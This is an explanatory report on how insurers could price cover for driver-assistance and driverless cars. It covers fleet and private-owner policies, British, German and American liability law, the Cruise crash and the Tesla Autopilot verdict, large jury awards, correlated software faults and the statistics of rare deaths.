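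An insurer could try to account for the software under the second factor by counting each FSD mile as half a mile. For a Level 4 car, it might argue that the relevant safety record is the driving system's. Either reading would bring the price closer to the real risk, but the commissioner would have to accept it, and the law was plainly written for human drivers. Changing the law would require another ballot measure or, if the amendment furthers the proposition's purposes, a two-thirds vote of the legislature.

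Lemonade sells ordinary car insurance in California but does not offer the FSD policy there. Proposition 103 may be one reason.

Approval is also slow compared with software releases. At Cruise's pace of roughly one major release a month, about three would come out during a three-month review. An insurer could instead ask a state to approve a pricing formula. For example, each new version might start with a 30% discount and move toward 50% only as its record of miles and claims grows. The regulator would review the method once and could limit how far the price may move.

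### Two kinds of cover in one policy

In a 2022 article, Benon proposed "split usage-based insurance" for privately owned Level 4 cars that people can also drive themselves. The price would change with the driving mode, as it does at Lemonade, but the policy limits and coverage could change too. In manual mode, the owner would have ordinary driver's insurance.

In automated mode, the cover would be based on the duties the owner still has. Benon takes these from a 2021 German law, which requires a "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the system or intervene in its driving. The vehicle's owner must insure that person's liability. Such a policy might also pay when an owner causes a crash by failing to install an update. Benon is unsure whether it would cost more or less than ordinary insurance, because there was no claims record to price it from.

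Ride-hailing insurance already works in a similar way. California divides a driver's time into waiting for a request, traveling to the passenger and carrying the passenger, and requires the company to provide specified limits of cover for each period. The app records when each period starts and ends.

Nobody has to supervise a Level 4 system, so the crash record in automated mode would reflect only the system's driving, which would remove one of the main difficulties with FSD. But takeovers would matter much more than they do at Lemonade. If the policy paid up to $1 million in automated mode and $50,000 in manual mode, a dispute over who was driving two seconds before a serious crash could be worth $950,000. The policy would have to define the moment of handover precisely, and both sides would need access to a record that neither the owner nor the carmaker could alter.

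## Policies for cars that no human drives: Waymo with Allianz, and Roamly

If no human can drive a car, its insurer doesn't have to separate miles driven by a human from miles driven by software, but it still has to work out whose liability it is insuring. In September 2026, Waymo and Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, agreed to develop insurance for Waymo's planned European robotaxis. In November, the Texas insurance business Roamly announced a policy for private owners of the Cybercab, a Tesla with no steering wheel or pedals.

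### What the companies have announced

The Waymo agreement includes motor fleet, general liability and product liability insurance, according to Browning's *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (2026). Motor fleet insurance covers crashes involving any of the fleet's cars. General liability pays for other harm the business causes, such as a visitor's fall at a depot. Product liability pays when a defect in something the company supplied injures someone. Waymo and Allianz also plan to handle claims digitally and research crashes and risk together, according to Herger's *Waymo Partners With Allianz For Their European Robotaxi Fleets* (2026).

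Waymo has time to settle the details, since it aims to open its Munich service toward the end of 2027 (Reuters, *Waymo to begin testing autonomous vehicles in Munich*, 2026). Berlin will probably follow (ntv, *Waymo plant Robotaxi-Start in München und Berlin*, 2026). Browning reports that the insurance will start in Germany and may extend to other countries later, while PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) lists London as well as Munich.

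Roamly's customers will each own a car. On November 13, Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy the Cybercab for personal use (Claims Journal, *Tesla Invites Select Customers to Buy Cybercab for Personal Use*, 2026). These owners must arrange their own insurance. *Roamly Targets Tesla* (Scott, 2026) reports that Roamly announced its policy on November 18, before the first deliveries in December. Roamly treats the Cybercab as a separate class of vehicle instead of adapting a personal car policy, and it gets the car's data through Tesla's built-in connection.

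| | Waymo and Allianz Partners | Roamly |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The operator of a robotaxi fleet | The private owner of a car |
| Cover announced | Motor fleet, general liability, product liability | "AV Insurance", with no list of what it pays for |
| Where | Germany first | US markets where Tesla sells the Cybercab |
| Price | None announced | None announced for the Cybercab |
| Also unknown | Policy limits, who besides Waymo has cover, how much loss Waymo keeps | Policy limits, which company pays the claims, whether cover continues when the car carries paying passengers |

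Coverage for paying passengers matters because Elon Musk expects most Cybercabs to end up in ride-hailing, which personal car policies usually exclude. It also matters which company bears the risk, since the business that designs and sells a policy often passes that risk to another insurer.

In *Safety, trust, and liability*, Allianz's autonomous vehicle expert Stefan Sellschopp describes in general terms how the insurer assesses driverless cars. It compares decades of human accident data with incidents involving automated systems to find where, when and in what conditions crashes happen. An insurer could use this comparison to vary a fleet's price with its operating conditions, but neither Allianz nor Waymo has said that Waymo's price will vary this way.

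The closest comparison for the price of insuring a Cybercab is the $0.31 a mile that Roamly charges to insure supervised Tesla driving, or $3,720 for 12,000 miles. Roamly (2026) launched this commercial fleet insurance in April, and it supplements an ordinary policy, according to Coverager's *Roamly launches FSD insurance*. A Cybercab policy has to cover a car with no supervisor and no other insurance, so its price could be quite different.

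Cybercab owners would also lose the use of their cars, even without a crash, if NHTSA restricted them, and liability insurance does not cover that loss. Tesla certified for itself that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA is investigating. By early September Tesla had not asked for an exemption from those standards, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Rollout of Cybercab Is Marred by Regulatory Probe* (2026).

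### How a fleet pays for its own crashes

A large fleet can choose which losses to insure. In *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the law firm Covington expects companies to adapt existing commercial insurance to automated vehicles for some time, and thinks this more likely than a new compensation scheme. Commercial cover usually comes in layers. The fleet pays each claim up to an agreed amount, called its retention, and an excess insurer pays the rest up to a limit.

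A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year, with claims at the rate in Swiss Re's 2024 study of Waymo, would have about 36 property damage claims and 8 injury claims. If they average $6,000 and $50,000 respectively, the claims would total $616,000 for the year. The table compares that year with one in which a single injury claim costs $4 million. In both years, the fleet pays the first $1 million of each claim.

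| | Ordinary year | Year with one $4 million injury |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet pays | $616,000 (0.6¢ a mile) | $1,566,000 (1.6¢ a mile) |
| Excess insurer pays | $0 | $3,000,000 (3.0¢ a mile) |

A fleet with a large retention already pays according to how well its system drives. If an update prevents ten claims, the fleet saves the money immediately, without waiting for an insurer to adopt a new rating factor or a regulator to approve one. The excess insurer has a harder time pricing its coverage. If the $4 million injury happens once in ten years, the expected cost is 0.3 cents a mile, but the insurer can't tell from a few years of claims whether such an injury happens once in five years or once in thirty.

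The fleet operator may also set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. The captive collects premiums from the operator, pays claims in the lower layer and buys reinsurance for larger ones. Claims still cost the group the same, but the group keeps any profit and has money set aside for injury claims that take years to settle. Where the law requires a policy from a licensed insurer, a local insurer can issue the policy and pass most of the risk to the captive. Allianz could do this for Waymo in Germany, though the companies have announced no such plan.

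If the fleet insures its lower layer instead, the insurer will normally use experience rating, in which the fleet's own claims help set its next price. Suppose the insurer expected claims of $900,000, the fleet had $616,000, and the insurer gives that record a credibility of 0.5. Next year's expected cost is then

0.5 × $616,000 + 0.5 × $900,000 = $758,000

The price falls by about 16%. If the $4 million injury counted in full, the same formula would give an expected cost of $2,733,000, and one crash would triple the price. Insurers therefore cap how much of any single claim goes into the formula. With a $250,000 cap, the expected cost after the bad year would be $858,000, and the insurer would add a separate charge for claim costs above the cap.

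Actuaries have long used experience rating for human-driven fleets. It suits a robotaxi fleet unusually well in one respect, because the same system drives every car and the fleet's record is therefore also the system's record. Its weakness is that it prices next year's software from last year's claims. Retrospective rating avoids that delay. The insurer charges a provisional premium and adjusts it once the year's claims are in, within an agreed minimum and maximum. The operator then pays for the software versions it ran, but has to wait for late injury claims before it knows the final price.

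### Why one car is harder to price than a fleet

None of this works for the owner of one Cybercab. At Waymo's rate of 0.43 liability claims per million miles, a car that travels 12,000 miles a year would have one claim about every 190 years. At the human rate of about 4.1, it would have one every 20 years. The chance of going ten years without a claim is 95% at Waymo's rate and 61% at the human rate, so ten years without one is weak evidence of how safe the car is. The fleet in the earlier example would expect about 4 claims a month at Waymo's rate or 34 at the human rate, so its insurer would soon know which rate was closer to the fleet's own.

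An insurer has to price a private owner's policy from the crash record of other people's Cybercabs. If Roamly insured 1,000 Cybercabs, they would drive 12 million miles a year and have about 5 claims at Waymo's rate. That record would be enough to show that the system is much better than human drivers, but 5 claims are far too few to set prices by city or software version. Tesla has the data for every Cybercab, while each insurer sees only its own customers' cars. Tesla also reports more than 15 billion miles with Full Self-Driving, but those miles don't supply the missing data because customers were supervising the software.

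Privately owned cars also vary more than a fleet's cars in how they are maintained and where they drive. A fleet inspects its cars on a schedule, cleans their sensors and replaces worn tires, and an insurer can check its records in one visit. Allianz's *Why Your Next Car Won't Drive Itself* adds that fleets can stay within mapped areas where conditions are fairly predictable, while private cars must be ready for anything anywhere. The difference in where the cars drive would shrink if Tesla limited the Cybercab to certain areas.

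A fleet operator can also refuse to buy unless the premium properly reflects its data, because it can cover more of its losses itself. In return, the insurer can insist on seeing the fleet's mileage and software versions. The owner of one car has no such bargaining power and may not be able to get the data. However, an insurer that covers one huge fleet is heavily exposed to one customer and one driving system, so it will want a higher premium for that risk even if the claims record is excellent.

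### Britain: the insurer pays first

The law also affects the price of insurance, because it determines how much of a crash's cost a motor policy must cover. *The road ahead*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the traditional test of the driver's fault, which is hard to apply to a car without a driver.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of an automated vehicle to pay anyone who suffers damage in an accident the vehicle causes while driving itself. The victim does not have to find out whether the software, a sensor or the owner was responsible. People insured under the policy can claim for their own injuries too, which a driver who causes a crash cannot do under ordinary liability cover. The rule excludes damage to the automated car itself, and a victim who was partly to blame receives less.

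The insurer can then recover what it paid from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim. In practice, the insurer has to prove a software defect instead of the injured person, and it can better afford the experts. If it can't prove one, the motor insurer bears the loss.

The legal scholar James Goudkamp calls the 2018 Act by far the most important British development on liability for automated vehicles. It has applied in England, Wales and Scotland since April 2021, but only to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves. The insurer can be liable even if the car only partly caused the accident, but the Act does not explain when a car that drove as well as a careful human has "caused" one. This matters for pricing because, if judges interpret the word broadly, insurers will pay for crashes that would have cost a careful human driver's insurer nothing.

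The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorized vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for making sure the car can still drive itself safely and legally. The Act also allows the government to license operators for journeys with nobody in charge, and to make them responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on the way. The law firm Weightmans writes that liability for collision claims shifts to the authorized entity. The entity may end up bearing the cost, but under the 2018 Act the motor insurer still pays the victim first.

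For insurers, the most useful part of the 2024 Act may be its power to make these companies share data with them. The regulations must specify the purpose of any sharing. Kennedys (2024), another law firm, quotes the government as expecting insurers to need vehicle data to confirm where the car was, whether it was driving itself and who might be responsible. Those data help to settle claims, but to price by performance insurers would also need miles by place and software version, so they should ask for pricing to be one of the listed purposes.

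Most of this system is not yet in force. In June 2026, the official text still marked the rules on authorization, operators and data as not in force. The part on permits for automated passenger services took effect on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Digital Policy Alert also reports that permits can last up to five years, but the first pilots will get about 12 to 18 months. Restrictions on how companies market automated vehicles take effect on January 7, 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The Department for Transport expects to implement the full Act from the second half of 2027. A robotaxi could therefore carry passengers in London before the authorized entity exists in law. If the car were not on the 2018 Act's list either, a victim would have to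 rely on ordinary liability law.

### Germany: the keeper is liable without fault

In *Liability and Safety*, Matthias Trüstedt, who heads property and casualty insurance at Allianz, explains that German law holds a vehicle's keeper liable for driving errors, poor maintenance and technical faults. The keeper is the person or company that runs the vehicle, usually its owner. A software error is treated like a brake failure. The victim only has to show that the damage happened while the vehicle was in operation. The keeper's motor insurer pays and can then claim against the manufacturer. Germany kept this system when it changed the law for automated driving in 2017 and 2021, adjusting only the liability limits.

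In Germany, the motor insurer pays even if the driver did nothing wrong, as Allianz's *Get ready for driverless driving* points out. An insurer therefore can't apply Waymo's American claim rate directly to Munich. The Cruise actuaries' fictitious fleet had 1,250 collisions and faced claims in 750 of them, because it wasn't responsible for the other 500. If strict liability turned a fifth of those 500 into claims, the total would rise to 850, or 13% more, without any change in how the cars drove. An insurer would do better to start from Waymo's crashes, work out which would have led to a German claim, and price those.

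As Benon noted, German law also requires a technical supervisor, whose liability the keeper must insure. If a supervisor approves a maneuver that causes a crash, the motor policy has to pay for a human mistake. An insurer should therefore ask how many cars each supervisor watches and how quickly supervisors respond.

Trüstedt argues that strict liability is the only workable system for protecting victims. The argument is a good one, since a pedestrian cannot prove which line of code failed, but Allianz also has a commercial interest in it, because strict liability keeps motor insurers at the center of every claim even when software does the driving. Trüstedt also wants manufacturers, authorities and insurers to run a Europe-wide database of every accident in autonomous mode. That would help insurers price new fleets if it also recorded the miles driven in that mode.

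### The United States: negligence or a defective product

American law has no general rule that a driverless car's insurer pays first. Apart from the limited medical benefits that no-fault states provide, an injured person usually has to prove either negligence or product liability. Negligence means that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Product liability requires proof that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

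If a Cybercab's software makes a mistake, an owner who looked after the car has not been obviously negligent. The case against Tesla may be stronger, but it costs more to bring because experts have to examine the software. Covington discusses letting personal car insurance pay victims first. The insurer would then take over the right to sue whoever was responsible, which is called subrogation. This would resemble the British system, but it would rely on insurance contracts and existing law.

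According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Happens to Auto Insurance When There Are No Drivers?*, existing policies add another problem because their wording assumes a human driver and ties liability to that person. A Cybercab owner with an ordinary policy could end up arguing with the insurer about whether the car had a driver. Roamly aims to solve this problem.

The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Developing News* reports that one of the society's task forces advised actuaries in 2018 to consider a shift from personal car insurance to product liability, and the higher costs per claim that would result.

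### One crash under each system

Suppose a driverless car fails to recognize a cyclist, turns across their path and causes $200,000 of losses. The car was in good condition and its software was up to date, so the software alone was at fault. In Britain or Germany, the motor insurer pays the $200,000. If it spends $20,000 on each attempt to recover the money and succeeds 60% of the time, such a crash costs the motor policy an average of

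40% × $200,000 + $20,000 = $100,000

In the United States, the result depends on what the cyclist can prove.

| Outcome | Motor cover pays | Product cover pays | Cyclist bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain or Germany (average after recovery) | $100,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| US: the cyclist proves a defect | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| US: the court treats a fleet operator as a negligent driver | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
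| US: the cyclist proves neither | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |

If the system causes one such crash every 10 million miles, the motor pure premium is 1 cent a mile in Europe. In the United States, it is 2 cents if courts treat fleets as negligent drivers, and zero if cyclists always sue the manufacturer instead, whether or not they win. Because the premium varies this much even when the cars drive identically, an insurer pricing a motor policy from a crash record has to estimate what share of the losses will fall under the policy by law and how much of that share it can recover.

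Recovering a payout from the developer achieves little when the developer also operates the car. If Waymo's software causes a crash, a successful claim moves the cost from Waymo's motor cover to its product cover. An insurer that provided both would be paying legal fees to recover money from itself, which is a good reason to buy the two together. Recovery from other companies would still be worthwhile. For example, the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds some of Waymo's vehicles, so a crash caused by faulty brakes could lead to a claim against Zeekr.

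Whether a loss counts as a motor or a product claim can still matter to Waymo if the two policies have different retentions. For example, if Waymo pays the first $250,000 of a motor claim and the first $1 million of a product claim, a $600,000 injury would cost it $250,000 as a motor claim and the full $600,000 as a product claim. Insurance Business' *Google joins line up of London robotaxi launches* predicts that reinsurers will look closely at how policies define a single event, because a defective software release could cause claims under motor, product and cyber cover at once.

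After a Cybercab crash, the owner's insurer and Tesla would have opposing interests, and the insurer would need Tesla's data to prove that Tesla's software caused the crash. It is unclear how much Roamly's premium should depend on the software. If injured people mostly sue Tesla, the liability part of the owner's policy will mainly cover poor upkeep and the cost of defending lawsuits, so better software will lower the liability premium only a little. If owners' insurers usually pay first, that premium should closely follow the driving system's record.

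### What the owner still has to do

Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Robotaxis Mean for Auto Insurance* suggests that private robotaxi owners would be responsible for upkeep and might buy insurance for that liability. Worn tires or a dirty camera can cause a crash that the developer's software would have avoided. In the United States, ignoring a warning about either could make the owner negligent, and the motor policy would again cover the loss.

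British law deals specifically with software. An insurer may refuse or reduce payment for an insured person's own injuries if the crash resulted directly from either of two failures:

- The person altered the software in a way the policy prohibits, or knew of such an alteration.
- The person failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical, meaning that the car was unsafe without it.

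Suppose the owner of the car that hit the cyclist had ignored such an update for two months. The insurer would still have to pay the cyclist $200,000, but it could recover it from the owner as far as the policy allows. A claim against the developer would be much weaker, because the developer had already fixed the fault. Few private owners could repay $200,000, so the motor insurer would probably bear most of the loss. The 2018 Act also lets the insurer refuse to pay the person in charge if the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

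Late updates can therefore raise the price for every owner. If 10% of owners put off an important update and their cars crash three times as often without it, the average crash rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 times what it would be if every car were updated. An insurer that looked only at the latest version's record would undercharge by a sixth. A fleet operator can update every car overnight, or keep a car off the road until it is updated. An insurer of private cars has to know which version each car runs, and could send the owner a reminder or charge more per mile until the update is installed.

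## Rare, very large losses: the Cruise crash and the Tesla verdict

A driving system that causes few claims can still be expensive to insure if some of them are enormous. If human drivers cause one injury claim per million miles and the average claim costs $25,000, the pure premium for injuries is 2.5 cents a mile. A system with a tenth of the claims at ten times the cost has the same pure premium:

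0.1 × $250,000 ÷ 1,000,000 miles = 2.5 cents a mile

The average claim can reach $250,000 even if most claims are small, because one $20 million claim among a hundred adds $200,000 to the average. Crashes involving driving software have already cost companies amounts on the order of $20 million.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, and fled. The robotaxi braked hard and steered to the right but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her 20 feet.

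Cruise described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). After a collision, the software either pulled the car over or kept it still, depending on what the car had hit and where. This time it wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over. All 950 units of the driverless system had the fault, in software dating back two years. Cruise took about three weeks to find out when it could happen again, using old driving data and simulations, partly because the circumstances were so rare. An insurer could not have found such a fault in the fleet's claims record.

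California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. According to TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident*, state officials called the cars a risk to public safety and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars everywhere on October 26 and recalled the software in November. In 2024 it settled with the pedestrian, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

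The crash was not the only reason for that decision. According to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Recalling 950 Driverless Cars After Pedestrian Dragged in Crash* (2023), Cruise lost more than $700 million in the third quarter of 2023, which ended two days before the crash.

For a fleet that has driven 5 million miles, a $10 million settlement costs $2 a mile, almost ten times the 21 cents in the Cruise actuaries' example. The fleet would have to drive a billion miles to bring that one settlement down to a cent a mile.

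### The $243 million verdict against Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV while Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

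In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. CBT News reports that it awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Automated vehicles* gives the award as $329 million, because that figure includes McGee's share of the compensation, which came to $129 million in all. Tesla's part is

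33% × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, which represents insurers, joined the Chamber in asking the appeals court to reverse the verdict.

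Florida's attorney general wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punitive damages.

| Possible result of the appeal | Tesla pays |
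|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $243 million |
| Punitive damages fall to three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $170 million |
| The court removes the punitive damages | $43 million |
| The court rules for Tesla | $0 |

More than seven years after the crash, the cost could still be anywhere in that range, and a new trial is also possible.

The insured part of the loss may be much smaller than the $243 million verdict. Florida and California generally do not let a company insure itself against punitive damages for its own misconduct, so a liability insurer might owe only the $43 million in compensatory damages. The insurer and its customer can therefore disagree about whether to settle. Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. If the verdict stands, accepting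 would have saved Tesla $183 million, but an insurer paying the whole settlement would have paid $17 million more than its share of the verdict. A policy for a driving system should therefore say who decides whether to settle.

The verdict is a poor guide to the cost of a robotaxi crash. With no human driver to share the blame, Tesla might have owed the full $129 million in compensation. But the jury blamed Tesla partly for encouraging the driver's inattention, which would not be an issue in a driverless car.

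### Will juries cancel out the savings?

Lawyers and insurers call an award of $10 million or more a "nuclear verdict". Juries returned 190 of them against companies in 2025, 41% more than in 2024, according to Connected's *Nuclear Verdicts Against Companies Hit Record High in 2025, Topping $25.6 Billion*. The count covers every industry, so it is better evidence about the attitudes of American juries than about cars.

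Against this background, an underwriter warned in Insurance Business in October 2026 that fewer injuries may not mean lower robotaxi losses. InsurTech Magazine (2023) had made a similar argument, though it also quoted an insurer who expected driverless cars to cause fewer and milder injuries because they brake sooner.

Which effect is larger depends on whether the system prevents the worst crashes as well as ordinary ones. In the table, human drivers cause 1,000 injury claims per billion miles, of which 998 cost $15,000 each and two cost $5 million each.

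| Driver | Ordinary claims | Very large claims | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 998 | 2 at $5 million | 2.5¢ |
| System that prevents 90% of both | 99.8 | 0.2 at $5 million | 0.25¢ |
| System that prevents 90% of ordinary claims only | 99.8 | 2 at $5 million | 1.15¢ |
| The same system, with juries awarding twice as much | 99.8 | 2 at $10 million | 2.15¢ |

In the last row, 90% fewer claims reduce the cost by only 14%, which is close to what the underwriter fears. But Waymo's crash record looks more like the second row, with serious injuries falling at least as much as minor ones. For such a system, very large claims would have to average about $117 million each to cancel out the saving. The Tesla verdict shows that a jury can award that much, but awards of that size would have to be typical, and mostly insurable, for the saving to disappear.

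Sensor records should also help a careful system, because they can disprove false claims and let both sides estimate early what a case is worth. They help the injured person just as much when the system was at fault, as Cruise's own analysis of its crash shows. Better records should therefore make outcomes easier to predict, but they lower the average cost only if the system was usually not at fault.

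### Policy limits

An insurer's share of this risk depends on the policy limit. PYMNTS reports minimums for driverless cars of $750,000 in Arkansas and $5 million in California, but some states require far less. *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026), a survey for Connecticut's legislature, found rules on liability cover for autonomous vehicles in 38 states, 19 of which set the same minimum as for ordinary cars.

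| State | Minimum liability cover |
|---|---|
| Arizona | $25,000 per injured person, $50,000 for all injuries in a crash, $15,000 for property |
| Texas | $30,000, $60,000 and $25,000 |
| Alabama | $100,000 for private cars, $1 million for commercial operators' cars |
| Arkansas | $750,000 |
| Florida | $1 million for on-demand networks, plus some ordinary cover |
| California | $5 million |
| Massachusetts (testing only) | Several policies, including $10 million of umbrella cover |

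IIHS's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026) reports that Arkansas requires up to $5 million in insurance for some vehicles. Even California's minimum would cover only about half of a $10 million settlement. A large operator can pay the rest, but the private owner of a Cybercab in Texas probably can't.

A low coverage limit protects the insurer from large verdicts, so the price of that coverage can follow the system's claim rate quite closely. The table splits the first and last rows of the earlier example at $1 million per claim.

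| Part of each claim | Human drivers | System with doubled awards |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 1.70¢ a mile | 0.35¢ a mile |
| Above $1 million | 0.80¢ a mile | 1.80¢ a mile |

For the same cars, an insurer that covers the first $1 million could cut its price by 79%, while one that covers the rest would have to more than double its price.

Policy limits also explain why a death can cost a robotaxi company's insurer far more than a human driver's. If a driver has a $50,000 limit, the insurer pays no more than that, and few people can pay millions themselves. If human drivers were liable for one death per 100 million miles, at $50,000 each, those deaths would cost their insurers 0.05 cents a mile. A robotaxi fleet liable for a tenth as many deaths, at $10 million each, would pay 1 cent a mile, or 20 times as much. Clyde & Co adds that product liability claims bring in commercial policies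 with higher limits.

### When one fault affects every car

Large verdicts make individual claims hard to price. A software fault creates a different problem because it can cause many claims in the same year.

If an insurer expects 100 claims and they are independent, the standard deviation is √100, or 10. Now suppose that the whole fleet's claim rate can also shift, so that the expected number is 100 times a factor with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. The variance of the total is then

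100 + 100² × 0.25 = 2,600

and the standard deviation is about 51. One pattern that fits these numbers is a fleet that expects 83 claims in nine years out of ten and 250 in the tenth, when its software has a serious fault. An insurer with five years of data has a 59% chance of having seen no bad year. It would then expect 83 claims a year and undercharge by 17%.

Adding more cars with the same software hardly helps.

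| Expected claims | Standard deviation if claims are independent | Standard deviation with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50% |

Covering several driving systems helps if their faults are unrelated. An insurer with six such fleets of 100 expected claims each would have a standard deviation of about 21%. At least six companies operate autonomous vehicles in Austin, according to Axios' *Assigning blame when robots drive* (2025). But Waymo drives so many more driverless miles than its competitors that the losses of an insurer covering every company would still depend mostly on Waymo's software.

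The insurer also needs more capital, the money it holds in case claims exceed premiums. European rules require enough to survive a year so bad that it happens only once in 200 years. Such a year has about 126 claims if claims are independent and about 276 with the shared fault. The insurer expects 100, so it needs capital for 26 more claims in the first case and 176 more in the second. If investors want a 10% return on that capital, the pure premium rises by about 3% and 18%, respectively.

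### Recalls, updates and cyberattacks

The example assumes that a fault lasts all year, but an operator can often remove it much sooner. If a faulty release triples the claim rate and the operator withdraws it after two weeks, a fleet with 100 expected claims a year will have only about eight more. An insurer should ask how quickly the operator can detect a problem and return to the previous version. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* recommends that underwriters look at how operators handle rollbacks, and that policies require operators to disclose release notes.

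A fault can lead to a recall without having caused many claims. Cruise's recall affected every car, but the fault became known through one crash. Waymo also recalled its software over how its cars behaved around school buses (Actuarial Review, *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road*). A recall is still a good reason to give less weight to claims from before the fix.

Regulators can change a whole fleet's risk as suddenly as a software update can. In November 2026, Waymo temporarily stopped driving on freeways after California imposed new restrictions (Carlson and Lung, 2026, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV*). If city miles cost more to insure than freeway miles, a single average price per mile would immediately become too low.

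A cyberattack may leave no time to withdraw the cars. If attackers took control of 3,000 cars and 1% of those cars injured someone, the fleet would have 30 injury claims within minutes. At the injury claim rate in Swiss Re's 2024 study, a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would take almost four years to have that many. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicles are rewriting motor insurance* treats cyber liability as an intrinsic part of running self-driving cars.

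Who pays then depends on the policy wording. If the 30 claims cost $50,000 each and the fleet pays the first $1 million of any event, the insurer owes $500,000 when the attack counts as one event and nothing when it counts as 30 separate events.

### What reinsurers will take

An insurer can pass some of this risk to a reinsurer. In a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of both premiums and losses. The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, reports that new quota shares for American commercial vehicles are very hard to arrange because the business has lost so much money. Reinsurers that do take part often cap their losses.

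Capped reinsurance covers a smaller share of the losses when a shared fault causes many claims, which is when the insurer needs it most. If a reinsurer takes half of the losses, but never more than the cost of 75 claims, it pays for half of the 83 claims in an ordinary year. In the year with 250 claims, it pays for 75 and the insurer pays for the other 175, or 70% of the total.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes a federal backstop for linked AI losses that private insurers can't absorb. A backstop seems premature for robotaxis. Waymo's parent company could pay for a year of very large losses itself, and a government guarantee would weaken an operator's incentive to catch faults early. The best argument for a backstop is the risk of a mass cyberattack, which could hit several fleets at once.

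The wider insurance industry is in little immediate danger. Car insurance brings in about 44% of American property and casualty premiums, but the rating agency Fitch expects autonomous vehicles to have only a modest effect on car insurers' credit over the next decade (Wells, 2026, *Fitch warns of structural shift as AV liability moves toward manufacturers*).

### Too few deaths to measure

Deaths can lead to some of the largest claims, and they are the hardest to predict from a system's record. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about

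e^(−0.0000000109 × n)

A fleet with a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles would have about a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If a fleet does drive that far without one, its operator can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock considered it impractical to drive 275 million test miles before launch, because 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. At its spring pace of 51 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million about a week later.

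But Waymo's driverless cars have been in at least two fatal crashes, one in San Francisco in January 2025 and one in Tempe, Arizona, that September. In both, another road user ran into the Waymo. Each death in the record raises the distance the cars must drive to support the same claim.

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
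| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

With two deaths, Waymo would reach the required distance around the end of 2027 if its pace stayed the same and nobody else died. Its insurer probably owes little for either crash and might therefore prefer to count only deaths for which Waymo could be liable. It would then need a human benchmark that leaves out the same kinds of deaths. The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo because it includes deaths on rural roads and on motorcycles.

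Showing that a system is no worse than human drivers is also much easier than measuring its death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths, to estimate that rate to within 20%. At Waymo's spring pace, that would take 43 years.

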